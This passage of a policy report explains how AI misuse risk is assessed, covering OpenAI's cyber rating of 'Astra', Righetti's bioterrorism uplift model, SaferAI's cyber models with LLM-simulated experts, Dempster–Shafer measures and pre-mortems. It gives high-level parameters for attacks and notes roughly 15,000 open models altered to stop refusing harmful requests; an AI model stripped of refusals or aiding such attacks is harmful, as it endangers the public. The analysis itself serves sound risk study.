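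By 1 September OpenAI had run more evaluations and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). It reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 rules required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the rating raised the standard of protection but did not forbid a release.

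OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra in 25 days, but long studies have not settled the doubts behind the 2025 biology ratings. One likely reason is that testers can safely watch a model break into a copy of a real network, but nobody can safely test whether a novice's pathogen works.

### Objections to the approach

A capability threshold does not measure the size of a risk. Two models can both be rated High even if a hundred vetted laboratories use one and a hundred million people use the other. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. Defenders of thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to trigger safeguards, and that a rough judgement is enough when those safeguards impose little burden.

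This reply weakens as measures get more expensive. In the earlier example, a delay that cost $10 billion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an attack were above 20%. Anyone considering such a delay needs to estimate that chance, which analysts can do only by converting the threshold into a probability of harm. Even when safeguards are cheap, developers have to decide how much protection is enough. OpenAI's rules require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

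Saturated tests create a different problem. If every capable model passes them, developers can never rule danger out, and saying so no longer helps an official tell one model from another. Anthropic concedes much of this. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case. Astra shows that better evidence can sometimes end the uncertainty. Where it can't, a developer might keep the safeguards on, as Anthropic has done in biology, where it considers the burden reasonable. That may not work at higher levels. Anthropic warns that one company may be unable to provide some protections, such as those against the most capable state hackers, so a precautionary rule could require protections that no developer can provide alone.

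Developers also choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret the results themselves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2025 the company applied Level 3 to Opus 4, and ruled out the need for Level 4, without having publicly defined it. Anthropic answered that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier policy. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

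Outside testing is a partial answer. SecureBio's findings on ChatGPT agent are public, including some that made the system look more dangerous. But OpenAI promises outside evaluations only when it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and when they are "available and feasible". Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but these did not yet apply to its models when it adopted the policy in February. Until such reviews are routine, outsiders have more reason to question a finding that a model is below a threshold, which saves the developer money, than a precautionary rating, which adds expense but can also advertise a powerful product.

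### Legal duties to estimate risk

Lawmakers have begun to require more than a comparison with a threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls on providers of the most advanced models to do both systemic risk modelling and systemic risk estimation. Touzet and colleagues describe these as mapping the steps that lead to harm and then judging how likely and severe the harm would be. The Code asks for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

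California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish their assessments and protective measures. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count in California but fall below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which is thousands of casualties. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes account of frontier safety laws and commits the company to developing risk scenarios for "foreseeable and material" risks. Both the Code and the Californian law largely leave the method of assessment to the developer, so two companies could assess the same danger in ways that a regulator cannot compare.

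## Calculating the risk with models and expert estimates

A regulator could compare two companies' assessments if both expressed the danger in the same units, such as deaths or dollars a year. Aviation already works this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that the US regulator requires failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can design to that limit, and an inspector can check the manufacturer's calculations. A vague term such as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues criticised, would be of little use to either of them.

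Supporters of quantitative models also argue that modellers have to state their assumptions. The sentence "AI could help novices build a biological weapon" leaves out how many novices there are, how many of them would want to build one, and what else might stop them. A modeller has to write down a value for each, and anyone who disagrees can point to the value they dispute.

Analysts can also use numbers to see which of their disagreements matter. Two analysts might argue at length over whether an engineered epidemic would kill 2 million people or 3 million, and barely notice that one expects an attempt every 10 years and the other every 300. The disagreement about deaths changes the estimated yearly harm by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 30 for the disagreement about frequency, so if there is money for only one study, it should be on how often people attempt such attacks.

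An estimate in deaths or dollars can also tell an official how much a safeguard is worth paying for, which a capability threshold can't.

### From capable people to deaths

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, tried to work out what a test result implies about the chance of an attack. His model covers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make a known virus and start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because too many members worked on the group's weapons, and the 2001 anthrax letters, because they did not cause an epidemic.

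The model multiplies six parameters: A, L, O, R, E and D. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people. The table uses the central values from the body of his report, and the two calculated rows use only multiplication.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
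| L: share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People who could do it (A × L × O) | 19,500 | 52,000 | 26,000 |
| R: share who would try in a given year | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.0059 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 |

The estimate of A, the number of people, has the best evidence. Righetti started from US statistics on degrees, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the whole world.

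Experts disagree far more about laboratory success, L. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle with a virus outside their own specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Much depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that, of those willing to spend a month on the project, 32% would carry on for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In a survey of experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts), the median estimate of a graduate's chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. These figures give an overall success rate of about 1%, and more than half of the successes come from the few who persist for a year. Because most novices give up within a few months, AI would have to speed them up a great deal.

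The practical obstacles in O include buying materials, setting up a working laboratory and avoiding the police. The report's text defines O as a success rate, and the calculations use it as one, but the summary tables mislabel it as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped". A reader who believed the label would take the graduates' success rate to be 74% instead of 26%, and would count almost three times as many capable graduates. The report also gives different values for O, with 26% or 33% in the tables and 50% in the text.

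People who succeed in the laboratory are likely to be unusually able or determined, so they should also do better than average at the practical steps. Righetti therefore set O higher than the roughly 20% he estimated for novices in general.

The willingness to try, R, is the hardest to estimate. Righetti compared it with assassination attempts on US presidents and with past terrorist plots, of which perhaps two in 30 years involved science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon. He gave PhD biologists a higher rate because they know more about what is possible and have a better chance of success. Some survey answers were as high as 100 in a million, which would mean about two serious attempts a year among the 19,500 capable PhDs in the table. That is hard to reconcile with the historical record, so he gave the survey less weight than the comparisons.

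E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti estimates a 40% chance that a known virus could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a virus, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds to 20%. He estimates D, the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off, at 2.5 million, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million based on natural epidemics.

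The attempts in the table add up to 0.77% a year, and a fifth of that is 0.15%. This matches Righetti's estimate of a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. His 90% credible interval, the range he believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 0.02% to 1.4%. He calculated these figures with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer drew a random value for every parameter from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times.

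The death estimates match less closely. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives about 3,800 deaths a year, but the simulation gives 2,000 (146 to 35,000). This is probably because 2.5 million is an average, which a few very large epidemics pull upwards, while 2,000 is a median. If deaths were distributed symmetrically around the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, the median epidemic would kill about 1 million people, and the multiplication would give 1,500. Rounding also makes the figures harder to reconcile. The values in the summary table multiply to 152,000 capable people, whereas the simulation gives 89,000.

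This difference matters to anyone weighing costs because expected harm is an average, and a median leaves out much of what rare catastrophes add to it. If Righetti's simulated results follow the same kind of skewed curve, their average is about four times their median, and his headline figures may understate expected deaths by the same factor.

### Adding AI to the model

Righetti then assumes that AI passes two tests. In one, a controlled trial finds that the share of graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI. In the other, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of US national security judges scores 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

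The trial result raises L for graduates from 1% to 11%. The other changes are Righetti's judgements. He doubles L for PhD biologists to 40% and raises it to 1% for other people. He also doubles R for everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something likely to work. He leaves O unchanged. Better plans would raise it, but many of the additional people who got through the laboratory stage would be less able than those who managed without AI, which would lower it, and he assumes the two effects cancel.

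With these changes, the simulated number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (range 0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year (range 1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses, the yearly chance would be 1.3%, with 52,000 expected deaths a year.

Making the changes in the table above one at a time shows where the increase comes from. The graduates' better laboratory success alone raises the yearly chance from 0.15% to about 0.47%. The assumed improvement in the other two groups brings it to 0.68%, and the assumed willingness to try brings it to 1.1%. A trial with exactly the result that Righetti imagines would therefore directly support only about a third of the increase. The danger also shifts away from PhD biologists, who account for three-quarters of the expected attempts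 without AI but only a fifth with it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own values. Their median estimates rose from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) for the yearly chance and from 2,000 to 8,000 for deaths. The six experts alone expected a smaller change in deaths, from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft and could have anchored on his numbers, so their broad agreement with him is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. Individual answers differed so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

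Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US emergency management agency, so his central estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year comes to roughly $100 billion. The delay in the earlier example costs $10 billion and halves the risk. Counting only the risk that AI adds, it is worthwhile if AI adds more than about 2,300 deaths a year. Righetti's central estimate is five times that, but the low ends of his ranges imply only about 1,000. He concludes that AI systems that passed the two tests would justify targeted safeguards and that the risk should still be weighed against other public health priorities.

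### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Righetti started from an imagined trial. The research organisation SaferAI wanted a method that could turn the scores developers already publish into estimates of harm, and update those estimates as models improve. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

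The method has six steps. The modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and dropping combinations that are unrealistic or nearly identical. Next, they break each scenario into the four factors described earlier: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage. The chance of success depends on a chain of tactics from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and the attacker must succeed at all of them.

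The third step is to estimate the baseline from incident data and case studies and have an outside expert review it. The fourth is to choose indicators, meaning test results that might show how much an AI system would help. Murray and colleagues used two sets of 40 tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards.

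Experts then use the indicators to estimate risk. They look at a task, imagine an AI system that can complete it but nothing harder, and estimate each factor for criminals who have that system. SaferAI ran a modified Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss each other's reasons and answer again. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have been too much work, so simulated experts supplied those estimates.

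The sixth step is another Monte Carlo simulation. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's. Suppose one expert gives 1 for each of two factors and another gives 10 for each. Their products are 1 and 100. If the simulation picked an expert at random for each factor, half of the results would be 10, which doesn't match either expert's estimates.

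Murray and colleagues build each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link events and each event has a probability that depends on the events pointing to it. This matters when several steps depend on the same thing. In an invented example, there is a 30% chance that a gang has obtained a very capable AI model. With the model it succeeds at each of two steps 80% of the time, and without it 20% of the time. Each step then has a 38% chance of success on average, and multiplying 38% by 38% gives 14%. But the chance of completing both steps is:

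0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 22%

The steps tend to succeed or fail together because the same model helps with both. A full network also lets an analyst reason from results back to their causes. If she learns that the gang has completed the first step, the chance that it has the model rises from 30% to 63%, and the chance that it will complete the second step rises from 38% to 58%.

SaferAI's networks are simpler than this. Experts estimate the chance that each tactic succeeds, assuming the previous one worked and the AI system has a given test score. Multiplying these estimates gives the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but an analyst could not use the network to revise her view of a half-complete attack. Righetti included no formal links and instead adjusted O himself.

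### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models available in October 2025 raised the expected yearly damage above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's skill at writing personal messages and gathering information on victims. Expected damage was even higher for a hypothetical system that could complete every task in both test sets.

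None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. A government that watched only for new, unskilled hackers would therefore miss part of the change. Murray and colleagues treat these results as illustrations of what the method can produce, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

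For example, estimated damage was oddly lower with AI than in the baseline in two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts partly justified this by arguing that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out the rare, very costly attacks. Suppose nine attacks in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $50 million, so the average is $5.9 million. An estimator who writes "about $2 million" for attacks with AI has doubled the typical damage but cut the average by two-thirds, perhaps without meaning to.

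### Experts simulated by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round study takes three to four months, and they cite a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants that needed several hundred experts. A language model can answer the same questions far faster and at far lower cost. SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to estimate as each of them would. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

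Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of 37. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much.

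The human panel might have exaggerated, so the gap does not prove that the simulated experts were wrong. But the simulated experts were also inconsistent. They sometimes expected less help from an AI system that could do a harder task, although the instructions stated that the system could also do all the easier ones. They also disagreed among themselves less than the humans did. Five experts simulated by one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement should not count as agreement among five specialists.

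Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a hacking test, described the system and showed the panel the scores of other systems. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the panels missed the true score by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores missed by 12 to 20. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the systems and the tests, which suggests that the panels used the information they had. The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty, and the ranges they considered plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

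Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies with simulated experts, whose estimates agreed with the human ones on most quantities. One exception was SaferAI's ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' written reasons showed that the question was ambiguous. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates were consistent. It is much easier to try a new wording on a simulated panel than to bring back nine busy specialists. But the human results were already public, so agreement after the rewording is weaker evidence than agreement on the first attempt would have been. Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

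Predicting an AI system's test score is much easier than predicting what criminals will do with the system. Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge this by treating success on their tests as necessary but not sufficient for an estimator to be reliable. For now, simulated experts seem most useful for finding badly worded questions and identifying which estimates a human panel should examine.

### Objections and replies

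Terrorists look for the weakest safeguard, so the probability that they choose a particular attack depends on the defences in place. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the department's model for giving terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, as if they were equipment failures. The committee advised officials not to base decisions on the model until the department had corrected the model's faults. If 80% of attackers use one route and 20% another, such a model implies that closing the first route prevents 80% of the attacks, but closing it may prevent almost none if the attackers can switch to the second.

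*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that even unbiased experts can give misleading probabilities, because attackers know things that defenders do not. For example, defenders might think a certain method has a 10% chance of working. A group that can test the method in secret will attack only if it works, so almost every attack will succeed. Multiplying the number of attacks by 10% would then understate the danger about tenfold.

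Modellers can partly answer this objection by letting attackers' choices change with their chances of success. Righetti did so by doubling the willingness to try. In his results, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only graduates' laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only their willingness to one in a million. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000. However, he considers such interactions hard to measure, and his doubling was a guess. Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they assume attackers will adopt AI faster than defenders. The objection is therefore most serious when analysts use these models to choose between defences, and less serious when they only estimate how much an AI model adds to a particular attack while defences stay the same.

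Critics also object that a model covers only the scenarios its makers thought of. Righetti left out states, larger terrorist groups and weapons that do not spread, and describes his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk. SaferAI's nine scenarios do not cover all cyber risk. Its method also has trouble with attacks that nobody carries out today, because the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero.

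Risk models can leave out scenarios, but people who assess risk without numbers overlook them too, so these omissions are a reason for modesty more than a reason to stop calculating. If one scenario alone causes more expected harm than a safeguard costs, the safeguard is worth having, whatever the risk model has missed. But a low estimate of total risk can't justify releasing an AI model without safeguards, because the missing scenarios might contain most of the danger.

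Critics who accuse these models of false precision are partly right. "$100 billion a year" sounds like a measurement, and a minister may remember it but forget that Righetti's range runs from $10 billion to $1 trillion. Modellers reply that estimates given in words are just as uncertain, but that the uncertainty is harder to see and correct.

Giving a range does not fully solve the problem, because the range reflects only the uncertainty the modeller put into it and leaves out the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. It can also hide a choice about whether to include extreme cases. In Righetti's comparison of sources on epidemics, most estimates of the average death toll lay between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. Murray and colleagues recognise a similar weakness in their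 own method, and suggest that officials might prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. Some analysts would go further and stop giving a single probability.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check the result. A decade without an epidemic would hardly help anyone choose between a yearly chance of 0.15% and one of 1.0%, because both make such a decade very likely. Experts who use models can also still disagree. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models.

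Analysts can check some of the inputs to a risk estimate even when they cannot check the overall estimate. A controlled trial can measure how often novices succeed in a laboratory, and testers can find out how many suppliers fail to stop a suspicious order. Willingness to attack is much harder to study, although Righetti thinks governments with secret intelligence could narrow the range of estimates.

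Predictions about cybercrime can be checked sooner because attacks are common. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, reviewers can look for the mistake. They would have to look carefully, since losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues report that ransom payments fluctuate widely from year to year, and that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data, now increasingly just steals it.

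## Describing the risk without a single probability

Righetti put a wide range around his 0.15% estimate, but he still had to choose a number for every step, including the share of science graduates who would try to start an epidemic. Some analysts think evidence this thin can't support a probability. They describe the uncertainty in other ways and look for measures that an official can defend even if experts never agree on how likely an attack is.

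### What a single number hides

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a partly seen die to explain the problem. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) An observer has seen three of the die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. Each of the other three may or may not have a star.

She can describe the chance of a star on the next roll in several ways. One of the three sides she has seen has a star, so she might put the probability at 1/3. But she hasn't seen the other three sides. She knows the chance is at least 1/6, because one of the six sides has a star, and it could be as high as 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank.

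A second observer who had seen all six sides and counted two stars would also say "one in three," but with far more confidence, because he would be uncertain only about the roll. An official who hears only "one in three" can't tell which observer gave the estimate.

Lohn argues that uncertainty about new and catastrophic AI risks comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Computer break-ins, by contrast, happen often enough for analysts to collect statistics and study how attacks unfold.

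Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, add a political argument. A government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the release of open-weight models, has to justify the restriction to the people who lose by it. If it relies on a probability, it has to explain where the probability came from. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Without comparable events or a reliable theory, a forecaster can offer only personal judgement and a good record on other questions.

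A forecaster's record is little help in judging their estimates of rare dangers, because someone who hugely overestimates rare catastrophes can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it, but the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

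Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about human extinction, which has no precedent. Misuse is a less extreme case, and they accept that the lack of comparable events is a matter of degree. Their argument is weak against an estimate of next year's losses from phishing, because investigators see thousands of cases. It is much stronger against a precise probability for an AI-assisted epidemic, because such an epidemic depends on the intentions of a few people nobody has identified.

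### Belief and plausibility

Lohn recommends two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. For the die, belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

An analyst can record both in a triplet of numbers that add up to one:

[certainty for, certainty against, ignorance]

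The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third, which is ignorance. If ignorance is zero, belief and plausibility are equal.

Ordinary probability has no separate place for ignorance. Suppose an informant who is reliable 80% of the time reports that a gang is using an AI model to attack hospitals. Lohn, whose own example is a witness in a murder trial, would put belief in the accusation at 80%. The other 20% isn't evidence that the gang is innocent, because an unreliable informant may still be right. The triplet of belief in the accusation, belief in innocence, and uncertainty is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The plausibility of the accusation is belief plus uncertainty, or 100%.

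To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn divides the certainty for an event by the sum of the certainties for and against it. This gives 1/3 for the die, assuming that the hidden sides have the same mix as the visible ones. Someone who assumed that half of the hidden sides had stars would get 5/12, or 42%. The formula also fails in extreme cases. An analyst with very little evidence for an attack and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], would have to call the attack certain. Converting a triplet into a probability therefore still involves guesswork, but the triplet shows how much.

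Lohn applies the idea to a study in which one group of experts gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and a more sceptical group gave 0.1%. A probability of 25% could stand for either of these triplets:

| Triplet | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

An expert with the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and thinks the catastrophe unlikely, while an expert with the second knows almost nothing and can't rule it out. The two groups could even see equally strong evidence for extinction. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against extinction and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups meant this, and their stated reasons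 suggest that they did weigh the evidence for extinction differently, but nobody had asked the questions that would settle it.

He advises officials to keep asking for a probability, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it.

### Combining two analysts

Suppose an official asks whether criminals will use a new model to shut down a hospital within a year. Analyst A has studied criminals' conversations and gives [0.4, 0.1, 0.5]. Analyst B has tested hospitals' defences and gives [0.1, 0.6, 0.3]. The first step under the rules in Lohn's appendix is to multiply each of A's numbers by each of B's.

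| | B: for (0.1) | B: against (0.6) | B: ignorance (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: for (0.4)** | 0.04 for | 0.24 conflict | 0.12 for |
| **A: against (0.1)** | 0.01 conflict | 0.06 against | 0.03 against |
| **A: ignorance (0.5)** | 0.05 for | 0.30 against | 0.15 ignorance |

When only one analyst has evidence, that evidence counts toward the totals. The totals are 0.21 in favor, 0.39 against, 0.15 for ignorance and 0.25 for conflict.

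The analysts then have to decide how to treat the conflict. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance, which gives [0.21, 0.39, 0.40], a belief of 21% and a plausibility of 61%. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other totals by 0.75 so that they add up to one, which gives [0.28, 0.52, 0.20], a belief of 28% and a plausibility of 48%. Under Dempster's rule, the combined ignorance is lower than either analyst's own, even though they disagree. Lohn suggests that Yager's rule may suit cases where the conflict comes from the experts' own partial ignorance.

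Both rules assume the analysts have independent evidence. If A and B had read the same reports, multiplying their numbers would count those reports twice. For such cases Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, which is closer to averaging. It gives about [0.24, 0.29, 0.47] here, with more than twice as much ignorance as Dempster's rule gives.

Lohn's example shows why it matters what experts mean by their numbers. Two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, the experts' combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If those remainders count as evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 4% under Dempster's rule. An official who wrote down only "15%" and "20%" could not tell which result applies.

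The best-known objection is that the rules can give odd results when sources conflict strongly. Lohn acknowledges this and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Suppose two investigators are trying to establish who attacked a hospital. The first assigns 99% to a gang and 1% to an employee. The second assigns 99% to a foreign state and 1% to the same employee. The employee is the only suspect both consider possible, so Dempster's rule discards the other suspects and assigns the employee 100%. Yager's rule assigns the employee 0.01% and the remaining 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but of little use to the police.

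The absurd result arises only when neither investigator admits any ignorance. If each takes one percentage point from the favourite suspect and gives it to ignorance, Dempster's rule puts the gang and the state at 49% each and the employee at 1.5%. Switching to probability theory doesn't avoid the problem, because Bayes' theorem gives the same answer as Dempster's rule when there is no ignorance. But the method needs careful handling because one percentage point can change the main suspect, and an official should see each investigator's triplet as well as the combined one.

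Lohn also concedes that experts asked for belief and plausibility are still trying to put numbers on something unknowable, and that they have less practice with these measures than with probabilities.

### Working backwards from an imagined attack

Triplets, like quantitative models, cover only attacks that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of risk analysis for frontier AI, because analysts cannot list the possible catastrophes they would need to assign probabilities to. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. Scenario methods are meant to help analysts identify more of the possible catastrophes.

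One such method is the pre-mortem, in which people assume that a failure has happened and work backwards to its causes. In October 2026, Harvard researchers applied it to terrorism in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. They ask how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack. They describe two hypothetical attacks and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may happen.

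Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that he expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded model that a company runs on its own servers. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Casper saw credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but found it hard to say when any particular danger would arrive.

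An expectation about which kind of model will be used in the first major attack can be proved wrong, since the attack might instead come through a company's model with the best available safeguards. But nobody can test it until an attack happens, and a single attack can't show what is typical. Another of Casper's expectations will be easier to check. He thinks open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading closed ones and might match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

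A pre-mortem is useful mainly for finding decisions that someone could still change. Casper points out that a keyword search on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up about 15,000 models that people have altered to try to stop them from refusing harmful requests. He also suggests that developers remove much hazardous biological research from their training data. An official can use this to work out whom to approach and about what without knowing the probability of an attack, but she needs more information to decide whether the benefit of a change outweighs the drawbacks.

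Because a pre-mortem starts by assuming the attack took place, it can make the attack seem more likely than it is. A story with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, comes true only about 3% of the time, although every added detail may make it more convincing. One remedy is to work backwards from the opposite outcome as well. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a study of forecasting by language models, includes a pre-mortem with two starting assumptions, first that the consensus forecast was much too high and then that it was much too low. An official could imagine that ten years have passed without a major attack, and ask her analysts to explain why.

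Scenario writers also have to choose which attacks to imagine. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a US defence news outlet, urges AI developers to treat conventional terrorism as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) points out that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology, while speculative worst cases shape many of the AI threats that analysts anticipate. If both are right, a set of scenarios about engineered viruses could leave officials unprepared for a more likely attack with guns or explosives.

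Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn policymakers against using fictional scenarios as predictions. Carpenter and colleagues try to avoid that mistake by combining scenarios with numbers. In what they call "dark speculation", analysts write and refine catastrophic scenarios and then estimate the likelihood and damage of each as an insurer would. This should turn up dangers that a purely quantitative model would miss, but the objections of Lohn and of Narayanan and Kapoor would still apply to the estimates.

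### Choosing a measure that suits many estimates

Officials can sometimes avoid the argument over probabilities by making a robust choice, one that gives acceptable results for every estimate they can't rule out. They first calculate the break-even probability, above which a measure is worth adopting, and then check whether the estimates lie above or below it. A risk researcher quoted in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, advises analysts to start with such thresholds, because a probability of catastrophe matters only for particular decisions.

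Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves an added risk of a $20 trillion loss. The calculation is the same as for the $50 million safeguards earlier. Half of $20 trillion is $10 trillion, so the break-even probability is 0.01% a year, or 1 in 10,000. Here are three analysts' estimates:

| Added yearly probability | Expected loss avoided per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
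| 0.005% | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 0.02% | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
| 2% | $200 billion | +$199 billion |

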